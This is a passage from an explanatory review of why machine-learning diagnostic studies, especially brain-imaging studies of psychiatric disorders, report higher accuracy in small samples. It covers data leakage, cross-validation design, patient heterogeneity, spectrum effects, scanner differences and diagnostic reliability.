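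*Machine learning as the new approach to understand biomarkers of suicidal behavior* describes a well-known 2017 experiment in which Just and colleagues scanned 17 people with suicidal thoughts and 17 controls while they thought about words such as "death" and "praise". Their model told the groups apart with 91% accuracy, but it had no predictive power once a later re-analysis removed the leakage from feature selection. Just and colleagues' paper, since retracted, had collected 254 citations.

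That figure comes from *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024), which measured the effect of the same mistake on real scans. The study used connections between 268 brain regions to predict age, attention problems and reasoning test scores in four datasets of young people, keeping the 5% of connections most closely related to each trait. It scored each model by the correlation between predicted and actual values. In a dataset of about 600 people, choosing the connections using everyone, including the people the model was tested on, raised that correlation from 0.01 to 0.48 for attention problems, from 0.30 to 0.47 for reasoning, and from 0.80 to 0.83 for age.

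So the leak distorted results most where the scans held the least information. It had the least effect on the largest of the four datasets, with almost 8,000 children. Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest that with thousands of people, the same features rank highest whichever fold the team leaves out. When they drew samples of only 400 from this dataset, the leak raised the correlation for reasoning by between 0.17 and 0.67. They predicted traits, not diagnoses, but the leak works the same way for both.

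### Five ways to validate a model on pure noise

Vabalas and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how this bias depends on sample size. They generated random data, giving each simulated person 50 features and one of two labels, with equal numbers in each group. An unbiased test should therefore report 50% accuracy. They varied the sample size from 20 to 1,000 and did 50 runs at each size.

They built the models in two ways. One combined a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries with a method that discards the least useful feature, retrains, and repeats. The other, much simpler, kept the ten features that differed most between the groups and fed them to logistic regression. They tested each model with five validation schemes, which differed in whether data from the test participants were used to choose the features and tune the settings.

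| Validation scheme | Test people influence the features | Test people influence the settings | Measured accuracy on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single split into training and test sets | No | No | About 50% at every size |
| Nested cross-validation | No | No | About 50% at every size |
| Partly nested, settings tuned on everybody | No | Yes | Close to 50% |
| Partly nested, features chosen on everybody | Yes | No | Above 50% at every size |
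| Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation of a finished model | Yes | Yes | Far above 50% in small samples, still above it at 1,000 |

Ordinary cross-validation gave its highest accuracies in the smallest samples, and the bias shrank as the samples grew. With the two methods that kept test participants out of model development, accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from 50% at 96.5% of the sample sizes, about the share expected by chance.

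In Vabalas and colleagues' tests, most of the inflation came from selecting features on the full dataset. When they nested the tuning but not the feature selection, both algorithms beat 50% at every sample size. When they nested the feature selection but tuned on the full dataset, logistic regression beat 50% at only 2% of sample sizes. The support vector machine, which has more to tune, did so at 56%, though its accuracy stayed close to chance. The researchers warn that tuning could matter more in models that rely less on feature selection. Their own models cut 50 features down to a few, as many studies of brain disorders do.

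With 100 people and ordinary cross-validation, the bias also grew as the number of features rose from 20 to 200. For the support vector machine, it grew as the tuning grid expanded from 4 combinations of settings to 400, but a larger grid made no difference to logistic regression. Models with more features per person overfitted more, and Vabalas and colleagues consider this ratio a good indicator of how much a model is likely to overfit. A study with 80 scans and thousands of features per scan is therefore at high risk.

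Combrisson and Jerbi found earlier that accuracies on random data exceed 50% in small samples, and concluded that small samples approximate true randomness poorly. But they used only ordinary cross-validation. In these simulations, nested cross-validation produced no such excess on the same kind of data at any sample size, so a small sample cannot be the cause by itself.

### When the data contain a real signal

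Pure noise is an extreme case, because most published models probably detect something. Vabalas and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a weak signal. They shifted ten of the 50 features by half a standard deviation in one group. Together these shifts put the groups √(10 × 0.5²) = 1.58 standard deviations apart, so the best possible classifier is right about 78.5% of the time.

With nested cross-validation or a single split, measured accuracy followed an ordinary learning curve. It rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77%, just below the ceiling, from around 700 people. Ordinary cross-validation gave higher accuracies and no such curve. With fewer than 60 people it often gave 100%, far more than any rule could achieve on new people. Larger samples did improve the models, but the bias in ordinary cross-validation shrank by more than the models improved, so its measured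 accuracy fell.

This result reproduces the negative association between sample size and accuracy with one population, one algorithm and no missing studies. Measured accuracy was higher in small samples than in large ones, although the large samples produced better models. The gap between ordinary and nested cross-validation was also smaller here than on pure noise, which agrees with the scan results in Rosenblatt and colleagues' work. The inflation should therefore be worst for conditions that leave only a faint trace in the data, as many psychiatric disorders seem to, and mild where a tumour is clearly visible on the image.

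### Trying many pipelines on the same test people

A team can overfit its test set by using it repeatedly, even if no test data leaks into training. In the simplest case, the team tests ten pipelines (combinations of algorithm, features and settings) on the same people and reports the best result.

The largest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If ten pipelines each have a true accuracy of 65%, the standard error with 50 test people is 6.7 points, so the best one will score about 65 + 1.54 × 6.7 = 75%. With 500 people, it will score about 68%.

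| Test people | Standard error | Best of ten, independent scores | Best of ten, scores correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.7 points | 75.4% | 70.2% |
| 100 | 4.8 points | 72.3% | 68.7% |
| 500 | 2.1 points | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 67.3% | 66.2% |

Real pipelines are never independent, because they classify the same people and tend to fail on the same difficult ones. If the scores of any two pipelines have a correlation of ρ, the gain from picking the best one is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because luck that all the pipelines share can't help one beat the others. At a correlation of 0.75, the gain halves. It can still be large in small datasets. Varoquaux ran almost 50 related analyses on meaningless labels, and the best reached 71% accuracy.

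The gain from picking a winner grows slowly with the number of pipelines. Reuse does more damage when each test result guides the next change to the model. Imagine t worthless rules, each no better than a coin toss, and n test people. On average a rule's score will miss 50% by 40/√n points in one direction or the other. The team keeps the rules that scored above 50%, reverses the ones that scored below, and lets all t rules vote. The vote will score

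Φ(0.8 × √(t/n))

on the same test people, which is about 50% plus 32 points × √(t/n) while t is much smaller than n. On new people it will score 50%.

The bias therefore depends on how many times the test set is checked relative to the number of people in it. With 50 test people and 100 rules, the best single rule scores about 68% and the vote scores 87%. With 500 test people, they score 56% and 64%. Hardly any team would do this on purpose, but a team that spends months trying processing steps and keeping those that raise accuracy is doing something similar, and published papers rarely report how many rounds there were.

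One remedy is Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, which adds a little noise to the scores so that repeated testing reveals less about the people in the test set. Varoquaux points out that it can't overcome the limits of a small sample. With 50 people in the test set, the score would be less biased but would still have a margin of error of more than ten points.

### Several records of one person

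Many datasets hold more than one record per person. A phone sensor logs thousands of short windows of movement, and a brain scan consists of many flat slices. If a team splits the records at random, the same person's records end up in both the training and test sets. The model can then get the diagnosis right by recognising the person, without detecting the disease.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate data leakage with four imaginary people. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Walking speed is a poor guide to the disease here, so a model tested on a person it has no data from would be right about half the time. But if ten recordings of each person are split at random into training and test sets, the model scores 100%, because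 each speed belongs to only one person. A recording at 0.4 metres per second, for example, must come from the slower healthy person.

They then compared the two ways of splitting on real data from 30 people who carried a phone while walking, sitting, lying down and so on. A program had to identify each activity from the recordings. When it was tested on new people, its error fell from 27% with two people to 9% with 30, and to about 7% when it trained on all but one of them. When the recordings were split at random, the error stayed near 2% however many people were included. The random split therefore inflated accuracy by about 25 percentage points with two people and by 5 to 7 points with 30, because accuracy on new people improved.

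Saeb and colleagues also simulated a diagnostic task with 4 to 32 people, 100 records per person and a known disease effect. Randomly splitting the records between training and test sets greatly underestimated the error on newly generated people, while keeping all of a person's records in the same set gave a close estimate. The underestimate was largest with few people and shrank as more were added, since it is harder to pick out one person among 32 than among four.

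Large neural networks trained on high-resolution images can still easily recognise individual people in much larger samples. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* cites an experiment by Yagis and colleagues, in which accuracy on the same dataset was 94% when they split it by slice and 66% when they split it by person. The networks can pick up scanner noise, head position and traces of image processing, which differ from person to person and have nothing to do with dementia.

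Duplicate records have the same effect. When Rosenblatt and colleagues duplicated 20% of the people in their dataset of about 600, the correlation for attention problems rose by 0.28, compared with 0.04 for age, which the scans already predicted well. Teams can also create copies by rotating or flipping images to enlarge a small dataset before they split it. *Review of deep learning models for Alzheimer’s disease detection* found that accuracies above 99% usually went with heavy use of such altered copies, and noted that most studies trained millions of weights on a few hundred people.

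Splitting family members between the training and test sets is much less of a problem. It made almost no difference in Rosenblatt and colleagues' full datasets, and it raised the correlations by 0.02 to 0.04 in a sample made up only of twins.

Pretraining a network on a large collection of unlabelled scans should reduce overfitting, because researchers then fit fewer weights to their own participants. But it causes data leakage if the collection includes the public archive that supplies the test scans, because the network has then already trained on the test participants' images. It is unclear which effect is larger in diagnostic studies.

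### Leakage that more data does not cure

A sample of 10,000 people would remove almost all the bias from choosing features using everyone's data, but none of the bias from a feature that reveals the diagnosis. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort leakage into eight types, which the table lists with an example of each. The last column is not part of their scheme and follows from how each type works.

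| Type of leakage | Example | Bias as the sample grows |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | Scoring a model on its own training people | Fades |
| Preprocessing on everybody | Filling in missing values before the split | Fades, unless the step copies people |
| Feature selection on everybody | Keeping the brain regions that differ between the groups | Fades |
| Duplicates | One scan entered twice | Fades slowly |
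| Illegitimate features | Predicting high blood pressure from blood-pressure drugs | Stays |
| Test data older than training data | Training on 2020 and testing on 2015 | Stays |
| Dependence between training and test data | Slices of one brain on both sides | Fades slowly |
| Test set unlike the population of interest | Leaving out borderline cases of autism | Stays |

The last type concerns who takes part in the study more than what data the model receives, and a study with this fault may still measure accuracy correctly for the people it tested.

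A scanner difference works like the blood-pressure drug. Suppose scanner A scanned 70% of a study's patients and scanner B scanned 70% of its controls. A program that recognises only the scanner will be right 70% of the time, whether the study has 50 people or 5,000. If anything, its accuracy will rise with sample size, because the program needs some data to learn what each scanner's images look like. Rosenblatt and colleagues found that correcting for scanning site on the whole dataset made no difference in their data, but they expect a large effect when one site scans the patients and another the controls.

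Keeping each person on one side of the split doesn't help here, since a new patient would also be scanned on scanner A. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, 2017) makes a similar objection to Saeb and colleagues. Splitting by person doesn't fix the problem when something other than the disease links a person's identity to the diagnosis.

Leakage of this kind can explain the negative association only if it is more common in small studies. It may be, because a single clinic might scan its patients on one machine and take its controls from another project, but there are no counts to confirm this. Leakage could also inflate accuracy in some large studies, which would weaken the association.

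Leakage can also lower accuracy. When Rosenblatt and colleagues used the whole dataset to adjust the scans for people's other characteristics, the correlations fell by up to 0.09.

### How common are the faults?

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews, covering 17 fields, that together found leakage in 294 papers. Because this total includes only known cases, it is a poor guide to how common leakage is. They call it a lower bound because most reviewers read only the papers, and errors are often in the code.

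Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars whose code and data were available. Four had errors that leaked information, and only those four reported that complex machine-learning models outperformed older statistical models. Correcting the errors reduced the advantage in AUC from 0.14 to 0.01 in one paper and eliminated it in the other three.

Medical audits mostly judge the risk of bias from the published text. In *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021) randomly sampled machine-learning papers from 2018 and 2019 and reviewed the 152 that built a model to diagnose patients or predict their outcomes. They rated 87% of the analyses at high risk of bias. Some 56% of the models had fewer than ten patients with the condition per candidate feature, and 39% handled overfitting improperly. Only 19 papers tested their model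 on a separate dataset.

Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model*, reviewed 36 machine-learning studies in cancer from 2022 and found that only one had justified its sample size. They could calculate the minimum sample size that a simpler regression model would need for 17 of the studies, and five reached it. The median shortfall was 302 people with the outcome being predicted, and machine-learning models almost certainly need more people than regression does.

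A high risk of bias is not the same as a leak, so counts of specific faults are more useful.

| Field | Fault | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from brain scans | May have reduced the features on the whole dataset | 10 of 57 |
| Phones and wearable sensors | Same person in training and test sets | 28 of 62 |
| Machine-learning diagnostic tests | Internal validation without appropriate safeguards | 44% |
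| Deep learning for Alzheimer's disease | Failed at least one of three criteria for credible results | 42 of 44 |

The brain-scan row comes from a review that Rosenblatt and colleagues cite, the sensor row from Saeb and colleagues, and the Alzheimer's row from the review that describes the slice experiment. The diagnostic-test row comes from *Empirical assessment of bias in machine learning diagnostic test accuracy studies* (Crowley, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020). The rows use different definitions, so they can't be ranked. The true rate in Alzheimer's research is especially hard to determine. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease* found that about 31% of studies cut their scans into slices or patches, and that few of these reported whether they split the data by person.

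Leakage through feature selection can explain a steep decline in accuracy only if it is very common, and the audits don't settle whether it is. Suppose 10 in 57 studies select ten of 3,486 worthless features using everyone's data, including the test participants', and the rest avoid this mistake. At 100 people, the leaky studies report 83% accuracy instead of 50%, which raises the average of all studies by about 6 points. At 1,000 people, they raise it by 2. Average accuracy would then fall by only 4 points over a tenfold increase in sample size, and by less if the scans contained a real signal. If half of the studies make the mistake, as Arbabshirani's remark about most studies implies, the fall is more than 10 points.

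### Do studies with weaker designs report higher accuracy?

Saeb and colleagues found that, in research on phones and wearable sensors, papers with leaky designs reported better results than papers without them, as expected if leakage inflates accuracy. The median error was 5.6% in papers that let the same person appear in both the training and test sets and 13% in papers that did not (median accuracies of about 94% and 87%). The two groups were cited almost equally often.

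Leakage probably doesn't explain all of the 7-point gap. The papers studied different conditions, and one sign Saeb and colleagues used to identify leaky papers was having more cross-validation folds than people. This is easier to spot in a small study, so the leaky group may contain a larger share of small studies, whose accuracies could be high for other reasons too.

Crowley and colleagues took 281 sets of results on machine-learning tests from 114 publications included in meta-analyses and estimated how much the diagnostic odds ratio varied with study features. The ratio was 2.11 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 3.1) when a paper didn't report its design, 1.67 times as high (1.08 to 2.59) when a study recruited people specifically for the test, and 1.27 times as high (0.97 to 1.66) in case-control studies, which gather known patients and healthy people separately. For a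 test with 80% sensitivity and specificity, an odds ratio 2.11 times as high would mean about 85% for both.

These features describe how participants were recruited and how carefully the study was reported. Poorly reported studies are often poorly validated too, so the result fits the leakage explanation but doesn't test it directly. The effect of case-control recruitment is small and could be zero. Any effect probably arises because such studies compare obvious patients with very healthy people.

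Pooling studies doesn't remove the inflation. In a meta-analysis of studies predicting which patients with depression will respond to treatment, Long and colleagues found that brain scans were better predictors than clinical information such as symptoms, with odds ratios of about 13 for scans and 5 for clinical information. In *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) argue that leakage in some of the original studies had carried over into these pooled figures.

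## Can differences between patient groups explain the fall?

Selective publication and leakage would both make the accuracies reported by small studies too high, but those accuracies could also be correct for the people tested. A clinic that needs 40 patients can choose people of similar age, symptoms and length of illness, so one rule may recognise nearly all of them. A team that needs 400 has to relax its criteria and recruit from a wider area. Its patients have less in common, so any single rule will miss more of them. Accuracy would then fall with sample size because larger samples are more varied, even if every team measured its accuracy correctly and published its results.

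Varoquaux mentions differences between patient groups as a possible reason for the decline in his survey. Hugo Schnack and René Kahn worked out this explanation mathematically for schizophrenia in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*.

### The schizophrenia plot

Schnack and Kahn collected studies, mostly from two earlier reviews, that used structural MRI to tell people with schizophrenia from healthy people. Accuracies ranged from 63% to 97%. Some studies with up to about 120 people reached 90% or more. Above that size, the highest accuracy fell steadily as samples grew, to below 70% in studies with more than 300 people.

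The decline is in the best results. The studies lie on or below a line that slopes down as samples grow, and some small studies did poorly too. Under Berisha and colleagues' upper-envelope conjecture, that line would mark the luckiest results at each sample size. Schnack and Kahn treat it as the highest accuracy a rule can achieve when patients are as varied as they usually are in a sample of that size, though they accept that unpublished failures may contribute.

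### How mixing patients lowers accuracy

A linear rule gives each person a score. Let d be the gap between the average patient's score and the average control's, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each group. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, the best threshold lies halfway between the averages, d/2 standard deviations from each. The rule is right about everybody on the correct side of the threshold, so

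accuracy = Φ(d/2).

A large difference between groups can be a weak basis for diagnosis. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.8 large, and in a study of 200 people it would be significant at p < 0.00001, but a classifier based on it would be right for only 66% of people. Reaching 80% accuracy requires a d of 1.68.

The patients may form two equally common subgroups whose brains differ from healthy brains in partly different ways. Schnack and Kahn use f for the share of signs that the subgroups have in common. An arrow from the average healthy brain to the average brain of each subgroup has length d, and f is the cosine of the angle θ between the two arrows. If the subgroups share every sign, the arrows coincide and f is 1. If they share none, the arrows are at right angles and f is 0. The value of f can be negative if part of the cortex is too thick in one subgroup and too thin in the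 other.

A rule trained on one subgroup measures people along that subgroup's arrow. Patients from the other subgroup reach only part of the way along it, so their effect size is f × d. A rule trained on both subgroups measures along the line midway between the arrows, at an angle of θ/2 from each. Its effect size is therefore

d × cos(θ/2) = d × √((1 + f)/2).

With d = 2, these formulas give:

| Patients tested | Effect size | Accuracy |
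|---|---|---|
| One uniform group | 2.00 | 84% |
| Two subgroups with half their signs in common, mixed in training and testing | 1.73 | 81% |
| Two subgroups with no signs in common, mixed in training and testing | 1.41 | 76% |
| New group that shares half its signs with the uniform group used for training | 1.00 | 69% |

Both losses are real, and adding patients from the same mixture would not recover them, but they depend on the rule being linear. Schnack and Kahn note that a non-linear model might learn to recognise each subgroup separately, although such models also overfit more easily.

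To draw a curve through their plot, Schnack and Kahn assumed that larger samples contain more subgroups. They set d = 2 and f = 0 and added a new subgroup for every 50 people, which on the scale of their plot means 50 patients and 50 controls. With H subgroups that share nothing, the effect size is d/√H:

| Sample size | Subgroups | Effect size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.00 | 84% |
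| 200 | 2 | 1.41 | 76% |
| 300 | 3 | 1.15 | 72% |
| 400 | 4 | 1.00 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.63 | 62% |

The curve follows the upper edge of the plot reasonably well, but Schnack and Kahn fitted it by eye, without searching for the best values of d, f or the subgroup size. They describe it as an indication of how heterogeneity could produce the fall. Any smoothly falling curve with three adjustable numbers would probably fit about as well.

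The chosen values also fit badly with other evidence. A uniform group with d = 2 gives an accuracy of 84%, but the small studies reached about 90%. The assumption that subgroups share no signs is harder to defend. Schnack and Kahn used studies that tested a model on new people to estimate the overlap between small samples, and got an f of about 0.6. If every pair of subgroups shared 60% of its signs, the effect size would stay above d × √0.6 however many subgroups a study recruited, and accuracy would level off at 78%. Heterogeneity would then explain a fall from 84% to 78%, about a third of the fall in the plot.

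The curve also keeps falling towards 50% as samples grow, which doesn't match real data. *Reproducible grey matter patterns index a multivariate, global alteration of brain structure* reports accuracies of up to 76% for schizophrenia in a multi-site analysis of 2,668 people, including some with bipolar disorder or ADHD. Even if only 1,000 of them were schizophrenia patients and controls, the curve would predict an accuracy of 62%.

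### Clear cases and very healthy controls

Patients can also differ in how ill they are, and controls in how healthy they are. Many studies recruit the two groups separately, and *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the typical result as a comparison between "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". Very ill patients raise sensitivity, and very healthy controls raise specificity. Medical researchers call this a spectrum effect because the study leaves out the middle of the spectrum between health and severe disease.

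An experiment on chest X-rays shows how large the effect can be when the sample size stays the same. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad, 2026) tested four existing models that score how well an image matches a written description, such as "a chest X-ray showing tuberculosis". It tested them on the same 200 tuberculosis images twice, once against images from 800 healthy people and once against images from 800 people with other illnesses.

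| Model | AUC against healthy controls | AUC against sick controls |
|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 0.953 | 0.647 |
| BioMedCLIP | 0.872 | 0.611 |
| CheXficient | 0.865 | 0.725 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.602 | 0.527 |

The loss ranged from 0.075 for OpenCLIP, a general-purpose model that could barely do the task, to 0.306 for MedSigLIP. If MedSigLIP's scores follow bell curves, its loss means that accuracy fell from about 88% to 60% in a sample with groups of equal size. Akhtar and colleagues did not train these models on the images, and both comparisons used 1,000 people, so neither overfitting by the team nor sample size can explain the loss.

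In a second dataset, from Vietnam, CheXficient separated tuberculosis from normal X-rays with an AUC of 0.945, but its AUC was 0.466 against pneumonia and 0.372 against lung tumours. It tended to give tumours higher tuberculosis scores than actual tuberculosis cases. The model seems to have learned to recognise abnormal lungs, which is enough to identify tuberculosis when every control is healthy.

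*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 studies of conventional tests, in which studies that recruited patients and controls separately overestimated performance about threefold. Measured by the diagnostic odds ratio, a threefold overestimate would make a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity appear to have about 87% for both. Crowley and colleagues found a much smaller effect among machine-learning tests, and it could have been due to chance.

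Studies whose controls have other diseases do not always report lower accuracy than studies with healthy controls. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* pooled studies of programs that detect dying bone in the hip. Sensitivity and specificity were 89% and 93% in the eight studies with healthy controls, and 95% and 96% in the four whose controls had other diseases. The two groups of studies could easily have differed in scan quality or stage of disease, so this result doesn't undermine the X-ray experiment, which used the same patients and models in both comparisons. It does show that the type of control group isn't always the main source of differences between published studies.

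A spectrum effect makes accuracy fall as samples grow only if small studies recruit more extreme groups than large ones. In the psychiatric surveys, nearly all the controls are healthy whatever the sample size, so any difference would have to come mainly from the patients. The depression studies that Chen and colleagues pooled fit this idea, since the larger studies for which they give symptom scores had recruited mildly ill patients.

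### Scanners and sites

Large samples usually combine several hospitals, whose scanners, settings and instructions to participants differ. These differences widen the spread of scores within each group, which is the denominator of d. Schnack and Kahn write the total variance as σ² = σ²(biological) + σ²(measurement). If scanner differences add as much variance as the natural variation between people, d falls from 2 to 1.41 and accuracy from 84% to 76%. Two patient subgroups with no signs in common would cause the same loss, so accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether scanners or subgroups are responsible.

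Better scans can reverse the loss of accuracy. Iwabuchi and colleagues, whose study is in the schizophrenia plot, scanned the same people at two magnetic field strengths. Accuracy was 67% at 3 tesla and 77% at 7 tesla.

Huf, Kalcher and colleagues (2014), in *On the generalizability of resting-state fMRI machine learning classifiers*, studied the effect of pooling sites without the complication of disease by using scans of 1,170 healthy people from 27 datasets. They trained a linear support vector machine to recognise a person's sex. They tested each classifier on people outside its training set and averaged the results over 1,000 random draws, so neither leakage nor the luck of a single draw can explain the averages. The table shows the four largest datasets.

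| Training site | Standard deviation of age | Accuracy on the same site | Accuracy on all other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 1.8 years | 79% | 61% |
| Cambridge | 2.3 years | 72% | 65% |
| Oulu | 0.6 years | 69% | 53% |
| ICBM | 17.9 years | 62% | 60% |

Beijing and Oulu, the two sites with the most uniform ages, lost the most accuracy when their models were tested on other people. ICBM, which had the widest range of ages, lost almost none, but its accuracy was already low. When Huf and colleagues trained and tested on a mixture of all 27 datasets, accuracy rose as the training set grew and levelled off at about 68%.

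A reviewer who plotted the Beijing accuracy, from 70 training people, beside the pooled accuracy, from 200, would see an 11-point drop with sample size that had nothing to do with bias. But the four single-site accuracies average about 70%, close to the pooled 68%. Uniform samples therefore produced the highest accuracies, much as in the schizophrenia plot, but their accuracies were not consistently high. The single sites had only 30 to 70 training people, so their advantage would probably be larger if the training sets were equal in size.

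### Unreliable diagnoses

Researchers judge a model by whether it agrees with a doctor's diagnosis, so even a perfect model will seem to make mistakes if the doctor is wrong about some people. The model agrees with the doctor when both are right or both are wrong, so if e is the share of wrong diagnoses and acc₀ is the model's true accuracy, the measured accuracy is (1 − e) × acc₀ + e × (1 − acc₀).

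Schnack and Kahn estimate e from κ, a measure of agreement between two diagnosticians that is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Taking e as (1 − κ)/2, they get

measured accuracy = κ × acc₀ + (1 − κ)/2.

| κ | Perfect model | Model with a true accuracy of 84% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 67% |

They suggest that this ceiling explains why the small schizophrenia studies level off at around 90%. But in trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, κ was 0.46 to 0.56 for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. With those values, the formula would limit accuracy to 73% to 78%, which small studies often exceed.

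The formula is probably too pessimistic. It counts every disagreement between two doctors as an error by one particular doctor, although either could be wrong. If both make independent mistakes at the same rate, e is (1 − √κ)/2, and the ceiling rises to between 84% and 87%. Doctors who disagree about schizophrenia are also more likely to be choosing between it and another disorder than between it and good health. A person with bipolar disorder who has been misdiagnosed with schizophrenia still differs from a healthy control, and a model may detect that difference. Research teams also often use structured interviews, for which Schnack and Kahn cite agreement of 80% to 94%.

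Unreliable diagnoses lower measured accuracy, so they can contribute to the fall only if large studies have more of them. This could happen when a large project pools clinics that apply different criteria or relies on diagnoses from routine records. If κ were 0.9 in small studies and 0.6 in large ones, a model with a true accuracy of 84% would score 81% in the small studies and 70% in the large ones. The surveys did not record κ for each study, so nobody knows whether the difference is that large.

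### Do models from large samples travel better?

If small samples are uniform, a model trained on one should do badly on patients recruited elsewhere. A model trained on a large, varied sample should keep its lower accuracy, because its training data include most kinds of patient. Schnack and Kahn found some support for this. In two of the smaller schizophrenia studies, the models lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the researchers tested them on an independent sample. The model in the one large study, with about 120 people per group, lost only 1 point. Schnack and Kahn estimate an f of 0.6 for the smaller studies and 0.95 for the large one.

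This evidence is weak. One of the two drops involved scanners of different strengths, and a third small study, by Kawasaki and colleagues, gained 7 points on its new sample of 32 people, a difference that chance could explain. Overfitting and selective publication would also lead small studies to lose accuracy on new people, because inflated accuracy doesn't carry over. A large drop after a small study therefore fits every explanation of the negative association.

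The large study, by Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, gives more direct evidence that patient groups can show different signs in their scans. About half of the patients in its original sample took an older type of antipsychotic drug, which affects a deep brain structure called the striatum, but only 8% of those in the new sample did. Removing the striatum from the scans lowered accuracy by 4 points in the original sample and hardly changed it in the new one, because the model had been partly detecting the effects of the medication.

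Nieuwenhuis and colleagues also trained a model on only the 10% of features with the largest weights. Accuracy rose to 86.8% in the original sample but stayed at about 69% in the new one. Schnack and Kahn interpret this as the model fitting the kinds of patient in the original sample more closely. Leakage could also produce these numbers, if the researchers ranked the features using everyone in the original sample before running cross-validation.

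A poor result at a new site can also come mostly from the scans. In *Generalizability of machine learning for classification of schizophrenia*, a model classified 73% of people correctly at its own site but 55% at another site with a different scanner, which is no better than guessing. Updating the model with extra scans that had no diagnoses attached raised accuracy to 70%. Such scans can correct for differences in how the images look, but they contain no direct information about which signs mark the disease in the new patients. Most of the 18-point loss therefore probably had little to do with the illness.

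A model trained on a large dataset can also fail to generalize to data from other sources. Akhtar and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on 5,280 chest X-rays from one dataset. Its AUC was 0.999 on that dataset's validation images and 0.629 on each of two outside datasets. Removing images that might appear in more than one dataset narrowed the gap but did not close it. Generalization probably depends on the variety of sources in the training set, which in brain imaging often increases with sample size.

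### Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment

If differences between patients explain the fall, accuracy should fall less for sharply defined diseases, whose patients should be more alike. Schnack and Kahn cite an earlier review in which studies of Alzheimer's disease reached high accuracy in both small and very large samples, while accuracy for mild cognitive impairment dropped substantially as samples grew. They attribute the difference to the looser definition of mild cognitive impairment, which can have many causes. The twelve Alzheimer's results in Teng and colleagues' review also show no decline.

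Bias would produce the same pattern, though. Alzheimer's disease visibly shrinks the brain, which gives a model a strong signal. Leakage inflates accuracy least when the signal is strong, as Rosenblatt and colleagues found when they predicted age from scans. A model that is right 95% of the time also cannot score much higher by chance. Mild cognitive impairment has both a vaguer definition and a weaker signal, so comparing it with Alzheimer's cannot show which of these differences matters.

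### Autism, from uniform samples to mixed ones

*A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers* contrasts two similar analyses that classified autism. Anderson and colleagues reached 79% accuracy in 80 people, while Nielsen and colleagues reached 60% in 964 people from 16 sites. Abraham and colleagues later reached 66.8% on 871 people from the same archive, so about 7 of the 19 points came from the choice of method. The other 12 points are more than chance would usually produce with 80 people, so differences between patients may explain some of them.

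Varoquaux notes that very few researchers have compared a uniform group with a large mixed one using the same methods. He names the study by Abraham and colleagues, which he co-wrote, as a notable exception. Earlier teams had typically used less than a quarter of the archive, probably to keep their participants similar. Abraham and colleagues started with boys from three sites and relaxed the criteria step by step until they included everyone, from age 6 to 64.

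| Participants | Sample size | Accuracy, same sites | Accuracy, unseen sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-handed males aged 9–18, three largest sites | 226 | 66.6% | not tested |
| Right-handed males aged 9–18, all sites | 420 | 65.8% | 69.7% |
| Right-handed males of all ages | 639 | 65.7% | 65.1% |
| Everybody, without the smallest sites | 736 | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| Everybody | 871 | 66.9% | 66.8% |

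Accuracy on the same sites stayed between 65.7% and 67.9% while the sample nearly quadrupled and became much more varied. If the number of unrelated subgroups had grown in step with sample size, as in Schnack and Kahn's curve, accuracy would have fallen from 66.6% to about 59%. Pooling also reduced the drop in accuracy at new hospitals, and with enough people in the training data, the models did about as well on unseen sites as on familiar ones.

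These results count against heterogeneity as the main cause of the decline in accuracy for autism, the condition with the strongest negative correlation in the surveys. They don't show that mixing patients is harmless, because the larger samples also gave the models more people to learn from, which may have hidden a loss of accuracy from the greater variety. Abraham and colleagues had also adjusted the scans for site, age and sex, which removes some of the differences that would otherwise lower accuracy. Even the 226 boys came from three sites, so they may have been more varied than the patients of a typical small study.

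To separate the effect of patient differences from that of sample size, researchers have to vary the patients while keeping the sample size the same. Benkarim, Paquola and colleagues did this for autism in *Population heterogeneity in clinical cohorts affects the predictive accuracy of brain imaging* (2022). They estimated each participant's probability of having the diagnosis from age, sex and scanning site alone, and used it as a summary of the person's background. They paired each autistic person with a control who had a similar probability, sorted the pairs into ten equal groups, and trained a model on every combination of five groups. All 252 training sets were the same size, but some contained people of similar background and others a wide mixture.

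In 290 people from the autism archive, the AUC under cross-validation fell as the sample became more varied (r = −0.63). In a second dataset of 126 people, it rose (r = 0.43). The second dataset was 36% female, while the first had only five women and girls. When Benkarim and colleagues analysed the sexes separately in the second dataset, accuracy fell as variety increased for both sexes.

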